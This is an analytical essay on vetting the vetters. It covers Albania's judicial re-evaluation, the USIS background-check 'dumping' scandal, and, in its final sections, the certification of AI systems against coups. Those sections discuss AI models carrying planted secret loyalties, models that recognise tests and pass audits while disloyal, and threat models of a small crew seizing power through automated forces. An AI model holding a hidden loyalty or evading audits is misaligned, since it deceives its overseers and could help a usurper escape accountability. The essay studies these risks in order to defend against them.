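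The appeals by public commissioners made the most difference. Magistrates appealed 295 times, and the chamber confirmed 30 whom the commission had dismissed or suspended, about one in ten. The public commissioners appealed 121 times, and the chamber dismissed 54 magistrates whom the commission had confirmed, about 45 per cent. They probably picked their strongest cases, so this rate does not show how often the commission was wrong. But if only the magistrates had been able to appeal, all 54 would have kept their posts. In the American nuclear programme, only the people being vetted can appeal.

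The screening of the vetters failed at least once. Luan Daci, a judge in the appeal chamber, had lost an earlier judicial post in 1997, which made him ineligible. Albanian courts convicted him of falsifying a document to hide this, and he lost his seat. By then he had already judged other people, including the prosecutor Besnik Cani. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Daci's presence had violated Cani's right to a lawfully established tribunal.

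In April 2023 the monitors learned that Albania's prosecutorial council might put Cani back in his post. They objected that the court had refused to order his immediate reinstatement and had instead recommended reopening his case. They argued that his dismissal remained in force until then. Their position kept one flawed appointment from overturning every decision Daci had taken part in, but it also meant that people Daci had judged had to go back to the same chamber for a remedy. The March 2026 figures include one case that the chamber reopened and decided differently.

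Critics also said that vetting had damaged the courts. Dismissals and resignations left the Constitutional Court, from 2018, without enough judges to decide cases, and a large backlog built up at the High Court. The Albanian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, raised questions about how to measure vetting's effects on the justice system. It also examined how the vetting bodies had treated the rights of those they investigated, and what prosecutors had done about the people those bodies dismissed. The European Commission (2025) reported that politicians and officials were still trying to influence the courts.

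Defenders of the vetting replied that the old courts had been worse. Politiko quotes the head of the US embassy, Nancy VanHorn, as saying that in 2016 a quarter of judges admitted there was corruption in their own court and 57 per cent admitted political interference. ISP (2026), an Albanian research institute, argues that publishing reasoned decisions has made transparency a daily practice. The US government had helped to monitor the vetting, so the embassy's praise is weaker evidence than the judges' admissions. Those admissions show that Albania had good reason to vet its judges, but not that the vetters reached the right decisions.

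### USIS and the unread reports

USIS was part of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) until the government privatised it in 1996. It became the largest contractor for federal background investigations. Its investigators interviewed applicants' employers and friends, checked police and credit records, and wrote reports. Other USIS staff had to review every report before the company sent the case to OPM. After a final review, the agency that had requested the investigation decided whether to trust the applicant.

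The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleges that USIS skipped many of the required reviews between March 2008 and September 2012. At least 665,000 cases, about 40 per cent of the company's total, contained one or more reports that no reviewer had checked. USIS staff called the practice "dumping" or "flushing". They used software to mark large numbers of reports as reviewed, starting with the simplest, and dumped the most reports at the end of the month, quarter or year.

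OPM's payment terms gave USIS a strong reason to submit cases without a proper review. OPM paid between $95 and $2,500 a case, and the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014) notes that 90 per cent of this was due when USIS submitted the case. A proper review took time and delayed the payment. OPM also paid USIS about $16 million in annual bonuses for 2008 to 2011, partly for speed. At least 75 per cent of senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and revenue.

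According to the complaint, the chief executive set revenue goals, the finance chief worked out how many cases staff had to review or dump to meet them, and managers passed the instructions down. When USIS paused the dumping during an OPM audit in 2011, almost $8 million worth of work piled up. The dumping matches the behaviour of the lazy monitor in Rahman's model, who clears everybody because nobody tests him.

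OPM should have caught the problem at the final review, but it had hired USIS to do part of that review. Under a second contract, a USIS team closed cases from all of OPM's contractors, including USIS. The Justice Department alleges that USIS staff used information from this contract to work out which kinds of cases OPM's own employees were likely to read, and avoided dumping those.

OPM came close to discovering the dumping in April 2011. It analysed the records for one week in February and found that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports. The computer records also showed that many of the reports marked as reviewed had not been opened by any reviewer. When OPM asked for an explanation, USIS blamed software problems. The alleged dumping continued for another 17 months.

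Blake Percival, the company's director of fieldwork services, brought the case to court. USIS fired him in June 2011, and he said it was because he refused to dump cases. He sued the next month under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and share any money it recovers. The Justice Department later joined the suit.

USIS said it had brought in new leaders and strengthened oversight, and 24 of its officials left. Its parent company went bankrupt in February 2015. In the settlement, the two companies gave up at least $30 million that they claimed OPM owed them. House staff had said the government was seeking more than $1 billion. The Justice Department noted that the claims were only allegations and that nobody had determined liability.

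### How much harm the skipped reviews did

OPM tried to measure the harm by rechecking past decisions. It examined a sample of 1,100 from 103,369 of the more demanding investigations in which USIS had both skipped a review and closed the case itself. OPM judged 90.7 per cent complete or adequately explained, 6.1 per cent incomplete but usable, and 3.2 per cent unacceptable.

The agency's own inspector general then reviewed OPM's quality assessment. His office's *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment* (2015) describes how staff re-examined 120 of the 1,100 cases and disagreed with 21 of OPM's favourable ratings. In 13 of these, a required check was missing and no note explained why. In five, OPM admitted it had overlooked a missing record. In the other three, OPM could not produce earlier files that contained known problems.

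OPM replied that the two offices had agreed on the method beforehand and that no agency had asked it to reopen any of the sampled cases. The inspector general had chosen ten of the 120 because OPM had found them incomplete, so the 21 disagreements cannot be projected to the rest. But he was right to reject OPM's claim that USIS did not appear to have deliberately closed cases improperly, because OPM had looked only at dumped cases, with no properly reviewed ones for comparison.

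Later evidence suggests that most skipped reviews did little harm. TIGTA's *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018), from the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, recommended prompt new checks on employees whose last investigation came from USIS in those years. But OPM found only two of 76 sampled reports on tax agency staff below standard, and TIGTA generally found nothing damaging in public records that the investigators had missed. TIGTA still had serious concerns about quality because the files contained little evidence of the investigators' work. A ruler who fears a coup could tolerate far fewer vetting mistakes than a tax agency can.

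Government Executive's *Contractors Are Still Taking Short Cuts on Background Checks, Audit Finds* (2014) reports that all three main contractors had let too many files through without review. One USIS reviewer signed off 15,152 cases in a month, which would have left about 42 seconds for each over 22 eight-hour days. According to Federal News Network, OPM had noticed one of two abnormal caseloads and missed the other. In 2014 OPM gave all final reviews to federal employees and let its contracts with USIS lapse.

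### Which remedies a coup-prone ruler could use

| Remedy | Example | Weakness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitors | Foreign judges in Albania | They could object but not decide | An ally with influence |
| Fixed terms | Albania's vetting bodies | The first deadline slipped | Someone who can make officials leave |
| Appeal | Albania's appeal chamber | One judge was ineligible | Independent judges or superiors |
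| Sampling of past decisions | OPM's recheck of USIS cases | Two offices disagreed about the same files | Complete files and outside reviewers |
| Planted test cases | Airport security | Staff may learn to recognise them | Testers who can keep a secret |

A ruler could start sampling tomorrow, because it needs neither courts nor allies. It is good at finding laziness, since skipped work usually leaves gaps in many files, but poor at finding a few deliberate favours. If ten of the 103,369 people in the USIS cases had been accomplices in a plot, a random sample of 1,100 would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. A disloyal chief would also make sure that their files looked complete. A ruler would do better to recheck everybody in the few dozen posts that matter most in a coup, using investigators who collect fresh evidence.

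A ruler can also plant test cases. Airports already do this with software that inserts false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags and records whether the screener notices. OPM could have slipped reports with an obvious gap into the queue at USIS. If 40 per cent of reports had gone unread at random, reviewers would have had about a 0.6 per cent chance of reading all ten planted reports. But USIS skipped simple, cheap reports first, so OPM would have needed to plant reports of that kind. Such tests work better against laziness than against a chief who plans to betray the ruler only once.

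Appeals can be heard without a court. In the nuclear programme a more senior commander hears them, and a ruler could appoint someone to hear complaints from officers the vetting body has rejected. Albania's experience suggests also appointing someone to challenge acceptances, since an officer who has been wrongly cleared will not complain. Both appointees would need protection from the vetting body's powers of arrest. Courts and elected governments provide that protection in Albania and the United States, but in a coup-prone state it may depend entirely on the ruler, in which case it would end if he fell.

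Whistleblowers depend on courts even more. Percival lost his job, but USIS could not arrest him, and the law gave him a share of the settlement. In a coup-prone state, an officer who accuses a security chief of plotting risks prison or death, and his reward depends on a ruler who may not survive the plot. A ruler could offer a secret channel and a safe posting abroad, but officers would use the channel only if they believed that the chief was not reading the messages.

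Fixed terms can make a vetting body less dangerous by giving its chief less time to build a following. Albania's vetting bodies were temporary from the start. The mandate of the first-instance bodies was due to expire in June 2022, but the monitors supported a limited extension, and the commission did not finish until the end of 2024. The appeal stage kept to its own deadline. *Constitutional Court attends the Closing Ceremony of the Transitional Re-evaluation Process* (Constitutional Court of Albania, 2026) records the official close on 17 June 2026.

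A ruler who fears a coup needs vetting for as long as he rules, so he could replace the chief regularly but could not easily close the service. A chief who knows when he must leave has less reason to stay loyal as the date approaches, as was the case for Chun Doo-hwan when he expected to be transferred. Fixed terms are safer if the chief expects a comfortable job afterwards and trusts the ruler to provide it.

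Outside monitors depend most on circumstances that a coup-prone state may lack. Albania wanted to join the European Union, so its politicians had a strong reason to let foreign judges read confidential files and criticise the results in public. The American inspectors work for a defence department under an elected president. In South Korea, the new inspectors answer to the same minister as the bodies they inspect. An autocrat's inspectors would probably answer to him or someone close to him. A foreign ally could supply more independent monitors, but they would learn which of the ruler's officers were discontented, and the ally might one day want a different ruler.

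## Who certifies the certifiers when a small crew runs automated state functions

Usurpers have always needed other people. Chun Doo-hwan needed friends with airborne troops, and Vladimir Kryuchkov failed in 1991 partly because officers he relied on refused to attack. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this need. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed one person or a small group, that person or group could seize power with hardly any supporters. A vetting body would then have far fewer people to screen, and each mistake would matter far more.

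### Fewer people who can refuse

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could openly insist on AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody, most likely an executive at an AI company, could give a system a hidden loyalty. A few people could keep for themselves systems that are much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

The argument assumes AI far beyond that of 2025, which surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power and can control robots that replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues thought this plausible within five or ten years. No state is known to run its army or police with a dozen people today. But a usurper would not need to automate everything, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

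Automation would also remove officials' ability to blow the whistle, refuse an order or carry it out badly, a check that no vetting body provides. Such discretion helped to defeat martial law in South Korea in December 2024. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that states serve people's interests partly because people staff them, and an officer who finds an order outrageous can use discretion. That discretion disappears as AI takes over the work, even if nobody is planning a coup.

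Replacing many officers with copies of one system makes the decisions less independent of one another. Suppose an illegal order goes to 20 commanders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If 20 copies of one AI system replace them, the copies will probably all decide the same way. If that system would also refuse such an order 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 obey could be as high as 90 per cent.

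The same uniformity would be an advantage if developers could make the system reliably refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. They admit that this is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may disagree about what the law says, and an army may not want its weapons to decide which one to obey.

### Three operators out of twelve

Some people will remain, because somebody has to give the systems orders and change their settings. Suppose that twelve operators run an automated security system and any three of them can command it. (These numbers are invented too.) If each operator is independently disloyal with probability 1 per cent, the chance that at least three are disloyal is

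1 − (0.99¹² + 12 × 0.01 × 0.99¹¹ + 66 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.0002

This is 0.02 per cent, or about one in 5,000. But suppose that one body picks all twelve, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that a plotter has captured it and filled the posts with accomplices. The risk is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent, more than 200 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the certifier. Even if an honest certifier never made a mistake about an operator, the risk would still be 5 per cent.

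A small crew also gives a ruler less time to notice a security chief placing his friends. The chief may have to influence promotions for ten years to put friends in charge of the capital's garrison, but he could get three hired as operators in a single round. But a ruler can investigate a crew of twelve several times over, which he could never do with an officer corps.

Dividing the choice of operators between two bodies reduces the risk only if every order needs operators from both groups. Suppose each body picks six operators and has an independent 5 per cent chance of capture. If the three accomplices can all come from one group, plotters need to capture only one body, and the risk rises to almost 10 per cent. If every order requires two operators from each group, the risk falls to about 0.26 per cent, most of it from the chance that plotters capture both bodies.

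This rule also lets either group block an order, so there is still almost a 10 per cent chance that plotters control at least one group and can paralyse the system, perhaps while somebody else attacks. The 0.26 per cent figure also assumes that the two bodies are independent. If one person appoints both chiefs, a single act of capture may be enough to control both, and the risk rises back towards 5 per cent.

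### Certifying the system as well as the crew

An automated state has to certify both its operators and its AI, because a small, loyal crew is little use if the system it commands serves somebody else. A Lawfare article on intelligence agencies argues that an agency has to check both whether a model is accurate and whether it is doing the job the agency believes it is doing.

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a foreign state, a company executive or a politician. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The case shows that a widely used system can favour one person in a way its users would not expect,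 though it does not prove that anybody intended this.

Opinions differ on how soon AI models could scheme on somebody's behalf. *AI Integrity* (2026), a June report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that they could not yet do so but might soon be able to. That judgement may already be out of date. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an outside investigation, published in August, of a hacking incident in which OpenAI's agents had used a shared message board. The agents could do more than answer questions, though nothing suggests that they were serving a hidden patron.

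*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who questioned models from outside mostly missed planted loyalties, while inspecting the training data revealed them.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, say that most outside auditors can only ask an AI model questions. This is like letting an investigator interview an officer but not read his file. In an earlier experiment they cite, auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

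Better questions would help only somewhat. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. A disloyal system could then pass every test, as a disloyal security chief might. Looking inside the model avoids this problem, but auditors may find it hard to distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about that person.

A secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, so auditors can list the likely beneficiaries and compare how the system treats each of them with how it treats others like them. The results depend on who writes the list. An auditor who works for the president may test for loyalty to a foreign government or a technology company but leave the president off the list.

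Companies have reasons to limit access, since training data and weights are trade secrets and a leak could help criminals or foreign states. MINT Research describes a trial in which AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, tested a Google model inside a sealed computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. This makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the test, but the auditor is still questioning the model from outside. Google's own services also helped verify the environment's security, so AVERI had to trust the company to some extent.

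Apollo Research, another evaluator, wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. This would be closer to reading the whole personnel file, including the corrections, but much more intrusive. Companies have little commercial reason to agree unless a law or a customer requires it.

### Auditors who work for the president

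Americans disagreed in 2026 about who should do the auditing. Dillingham and colleagues point out that all the bodies able to evaluate the most advanced models, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. Such bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but not for loyalty to the executive itself.

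The companies may not resist either, because they depend on the executive. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. A company might make its model favour the president without being ordered to, if it believed that doing so would win a contract or get approval sooner.

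An episode in June 2026 shows how strong this leverage is, although it did not concern loyalty. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to both worldwide. The department lifted the controls after more than two weeks.

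Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress, perhaps in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. A second version of their argument, FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, suggests placing the team in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The team would report to Congress and publish what it could. Until it exists, independent researchers could test the commercial models that many officials already use.

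In a country with elections, a new president's evaluators would have every reason to look for a loyalty to the old president, so the claim that the executive has no reason to look is slightly too strong. A company that planted such a loyalty would risk exposure after each change of government, which should deter some attempts. This would not help against a loyalty that enabled a president to stay in office illegally, because no successor would bring in new evaluators.

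An auditor under Congress would have weaknesses too. The president's party may control Congress, and the president appoints the head of the GAO with the Senate's consent, although for a single 15-year term. FAI also warns that the access that lets a government verify a model can be used to shape it. This applies to Congress's access too, so a second auditor would add another place where somebody could tamper with the system. The auditors could reduce this risk by inspecting copies they cannot change.

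### A licence to audit

Someone also has to decide which auditors are competent. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill on the subject in the House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire an "independent verification organization". An under secretary of commerce would license these organisations and could revoke their licences. An earlier draft gave this power to the director of CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

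The bill would give the auditors much of the access they need. Developers would have to give them access to staff, systems and unredacted records, subject to reasonable security rules, and the auditors would have to report any serious limits on that access. At least every six months, they would send their reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one.

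The bill is less helpful against AI systems loyal to the executive. Auditors must prove their independence from the AI industry, but the licensing provisions do not require independence from the government. The auditors would look for "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by deaths, injuries and property damage, and which excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A self-coup is not lawful, but the people carrying it out would say it was. A system that quietly hid evidence against its patron might not count as a catastrophic risk.

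The power to license auditors is a veto over who does the vetting. The under secretary would not choose a particular company's auditors, but could remove any auditor from the market. An organisation that depends on a licence for its income would have to think carefully before accusing the government of tampering with a model.

Letting evaluators certify themselves may be worse in another way. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the bill with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, which allowed self-certification. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This is plausible, given what happened at USIS.

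Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the fears of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Critics object that this would make dangerous models too hard to stop. For the narrower purpose of preventing a coup, the draft would help by making it harder for officials to threaten a company, but self-certified auditors would probably be too weak to find a well-hidden loyalty.

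Changing who pays for audits and who chooses the auditors could avoid some of this conflict. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule that companies pay for audits but do not choose the auditors. A panel with members from several branches of government could choose them, or a computer could pick at random from qualified auditors. Random selection would make it harder to place a friendly auditor with a particular company, but somebody would still decide who is qualified.

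States could provide an authority outside the federal government. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028. But Hashim reports that both the *FRONTIER Act* and Anthropic's draft would override such state laws. The *FRONTIER Act* would let state attorneys general receive certain reports and sue over violations of its reporting rules. If the federal attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore halt a state's case by bringing its own.

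Neither federal proposal had become law by autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Government help with vetting staff

The executive has also offered to help AI companies screen their staff. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, President Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to partner with willing companies to protect advanced AI. This help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and improving data-centre security.

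Companies have good reasons to accept government vetting, since they hold technology that foreign intelligence services want and cannot investigate an applicant's foreign contacts as well as a government can. Just Security suggests matching the checks to each person's access. Most employees would need little more than a check of their legal status and a search of official lists, while the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the strictest checks. The proposal is mainly meant to let foreign researchers keep working in American companies, since a cruder policy might exclude them altogether.

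Just Security also suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give the companies only its recommendations. This would avoid a problem with California law, which in many cases gives applicants the right to request a copy of an investigator's report and so could let a suspected spy read a counterintelligence service's findings.

A vetting agency's recommendation against an applicant is hard to challenge when it gives no reasons and neither the company nor the applicant can see the file. A company could legally ignore it, but few would want to explain later why they had hired someone the government had warned them about. The agency would in effect have a veto over who handles the most powerful systems.

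If the *FRONTIER Act* became law as well, one department would license those who check the systems, and other departments would help decide who operates them. All these departments answer to the president. The memorandum's stated concern is security, and it gives no sign that anybody intends to screen for personal loyalty. But the arrangement would make it easier for a later president with other intentions to influence both kinds of certification. A company could partly protect itself by having a second body, with no ties to the government's investigators, review each adverse recommendation.

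### Several suppliers, divided command and separate audits

Davidson and colleagues recommend that an army buy AI from several suppliers, that nobody be able to command enough automated weapons for a coup, and that separate branches of government share oversight. These safeguards resemble the old practice of setting guards against one another, but in each of them a single cause can make the separate parts fail together.

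| Safeguard | What it prevents | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company controlling all the systems | A shared AI model, shared software or a single buyer |
| Divided command | One person ordering a coup | One body choosing all the commanders |
| Audits by separate branches | The executive approving its own systems | One party controlling both branches, or auditors using the same AI |

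Suppose an army buys its systems from three companies, each company's systems have an independent 5 per cent chance of serving a plotter, and a coup needs two of the three. The risk is about 0.7 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a plotter has corrupted an AI model all three companies used in their designs, the risk rises to 2.7 per cent. Davidson and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that the suppliers also rely on different AI projects.

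If one disloyal supplier is enough for a coup, adding suppliers increases the risk. With three, the chance that at least one serves a plotter is about 14 per cent, nearly three times the risk from a single supplier. Having several suppliers protects against a coup only if the loyal systems are ready to stop the disloyal ones and somebody can order them to do so in time. An army that bought three kinds of guard robot but put only one kind in the capital would gain very little.

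A single buyer can also reduce the independence of its suppliers. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to buy models from multiple vendors, which should make it harder for one company to control the government's AI. It also directs them to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the termination rule applies to companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

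These terms have a sound military rationale. A company that can switch off an army's weapons has dangerous power, and Davidson and colleagues regard executives of AI companies as the most likely source of secret loyalties. But they also hoped that companies' terms of service would restrain governments, since a government cannot change a contract alone. If every supplier has to give up the power to refuse, five suppliers restrain a president no more than one would. Requiring both a company and a court to agree before a system is disabled would probably be safer than letting either disable it alone.

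Command could be divided by putting a different officer in charge of each small group of weapons, as with units now, or by requiring several people to approve the use of a large group, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Both would restore some of the discretion that automation removes, but both depend on who chooses the officers, as the example of the twelve operators shows. In a war, commanders will object that several approvals take too long, and a president may be able to suspend the requirement just when a self-coup is most tempting.

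Separate audits may be less independent than they look if they rely on the same company's AI. Dillingham and colleagues note that congressional offices mostly use the same commercial AI products as the public. If auditors in Congress used one of these models to search the training data of another model from the same company, a hidden loyalty in the first could help conceal one in the second. Davidson and colleagues raise the same concern about a single national AI project that audits itself. Auditors would do better to use tools from several developers and check some of the work by hand.

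An already powerful leader could dismantle many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that other powerful people might resist, and that many potential usurpers would act only if an easy opportunity arose. The second point is a good reason to divide certification early. Factions can more easily agree on who picks the twelve operators before they know which of them will control the choice.

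### AI screening also makes mistakes

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that using AI to judge people's loyalty cannot give autocrats the control they want. Any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. A better system makes fewer errors, but somebody still has to choose which kind to risk.

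The strongest point is that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people. Suppose ten people in a population of a million are real threats, and a system judges everybody with 99 per cent accuracy. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police then have to investigate roughly a thousand people for each real threat, or ignore most of the warnings.

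This applies much less to a vetting body. Among 5,000 officers, 50 of them disloyal, the same system would flag about 50 loyal officers and nearly all the disloyal ones, so about half of its warnings would be right. If it screened twelve loyal candidates for operator posts, it would wrongly flag one or more of them only about one time in nine, and the ruler could choose a replacement. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI works better on people the state already has reason to examine than on millions of strangers.

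Their other two objections apply to small crews as well. People learn what the system looks for and avoid it, and a plotter applying for one of twelve posts would prepare more carefully than an ordinary dissident. Officials also distort the data to please their superiors or serve their own ends. In 2022, officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A security chief who controls the data or the threshold could similarly make a rival's candidates look disloyal, and the ruler might mistake the result for an objective score.

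An AI system that screens operators is also a certifier, so somebody has to certify it. If it comes from the same developer as the system the operators will run, one hidden loyalty could affect both. Using it only for a first opinion, and having human investigators gather their own evidence, would limit the damage, but those investigators would need vetting too.

Anastasopoulos and Lian show that surveillance leaves rulers exposed to popular unrest, but rulers can survive it in other ways. They observe that Iran's cameras did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026, and that the regime held on through extreme violence. That violence required people who were willing to shoot. A ruler with automated forces could survive many more misjudgments of the public, as long as he misjudged none of the people who command those forces.
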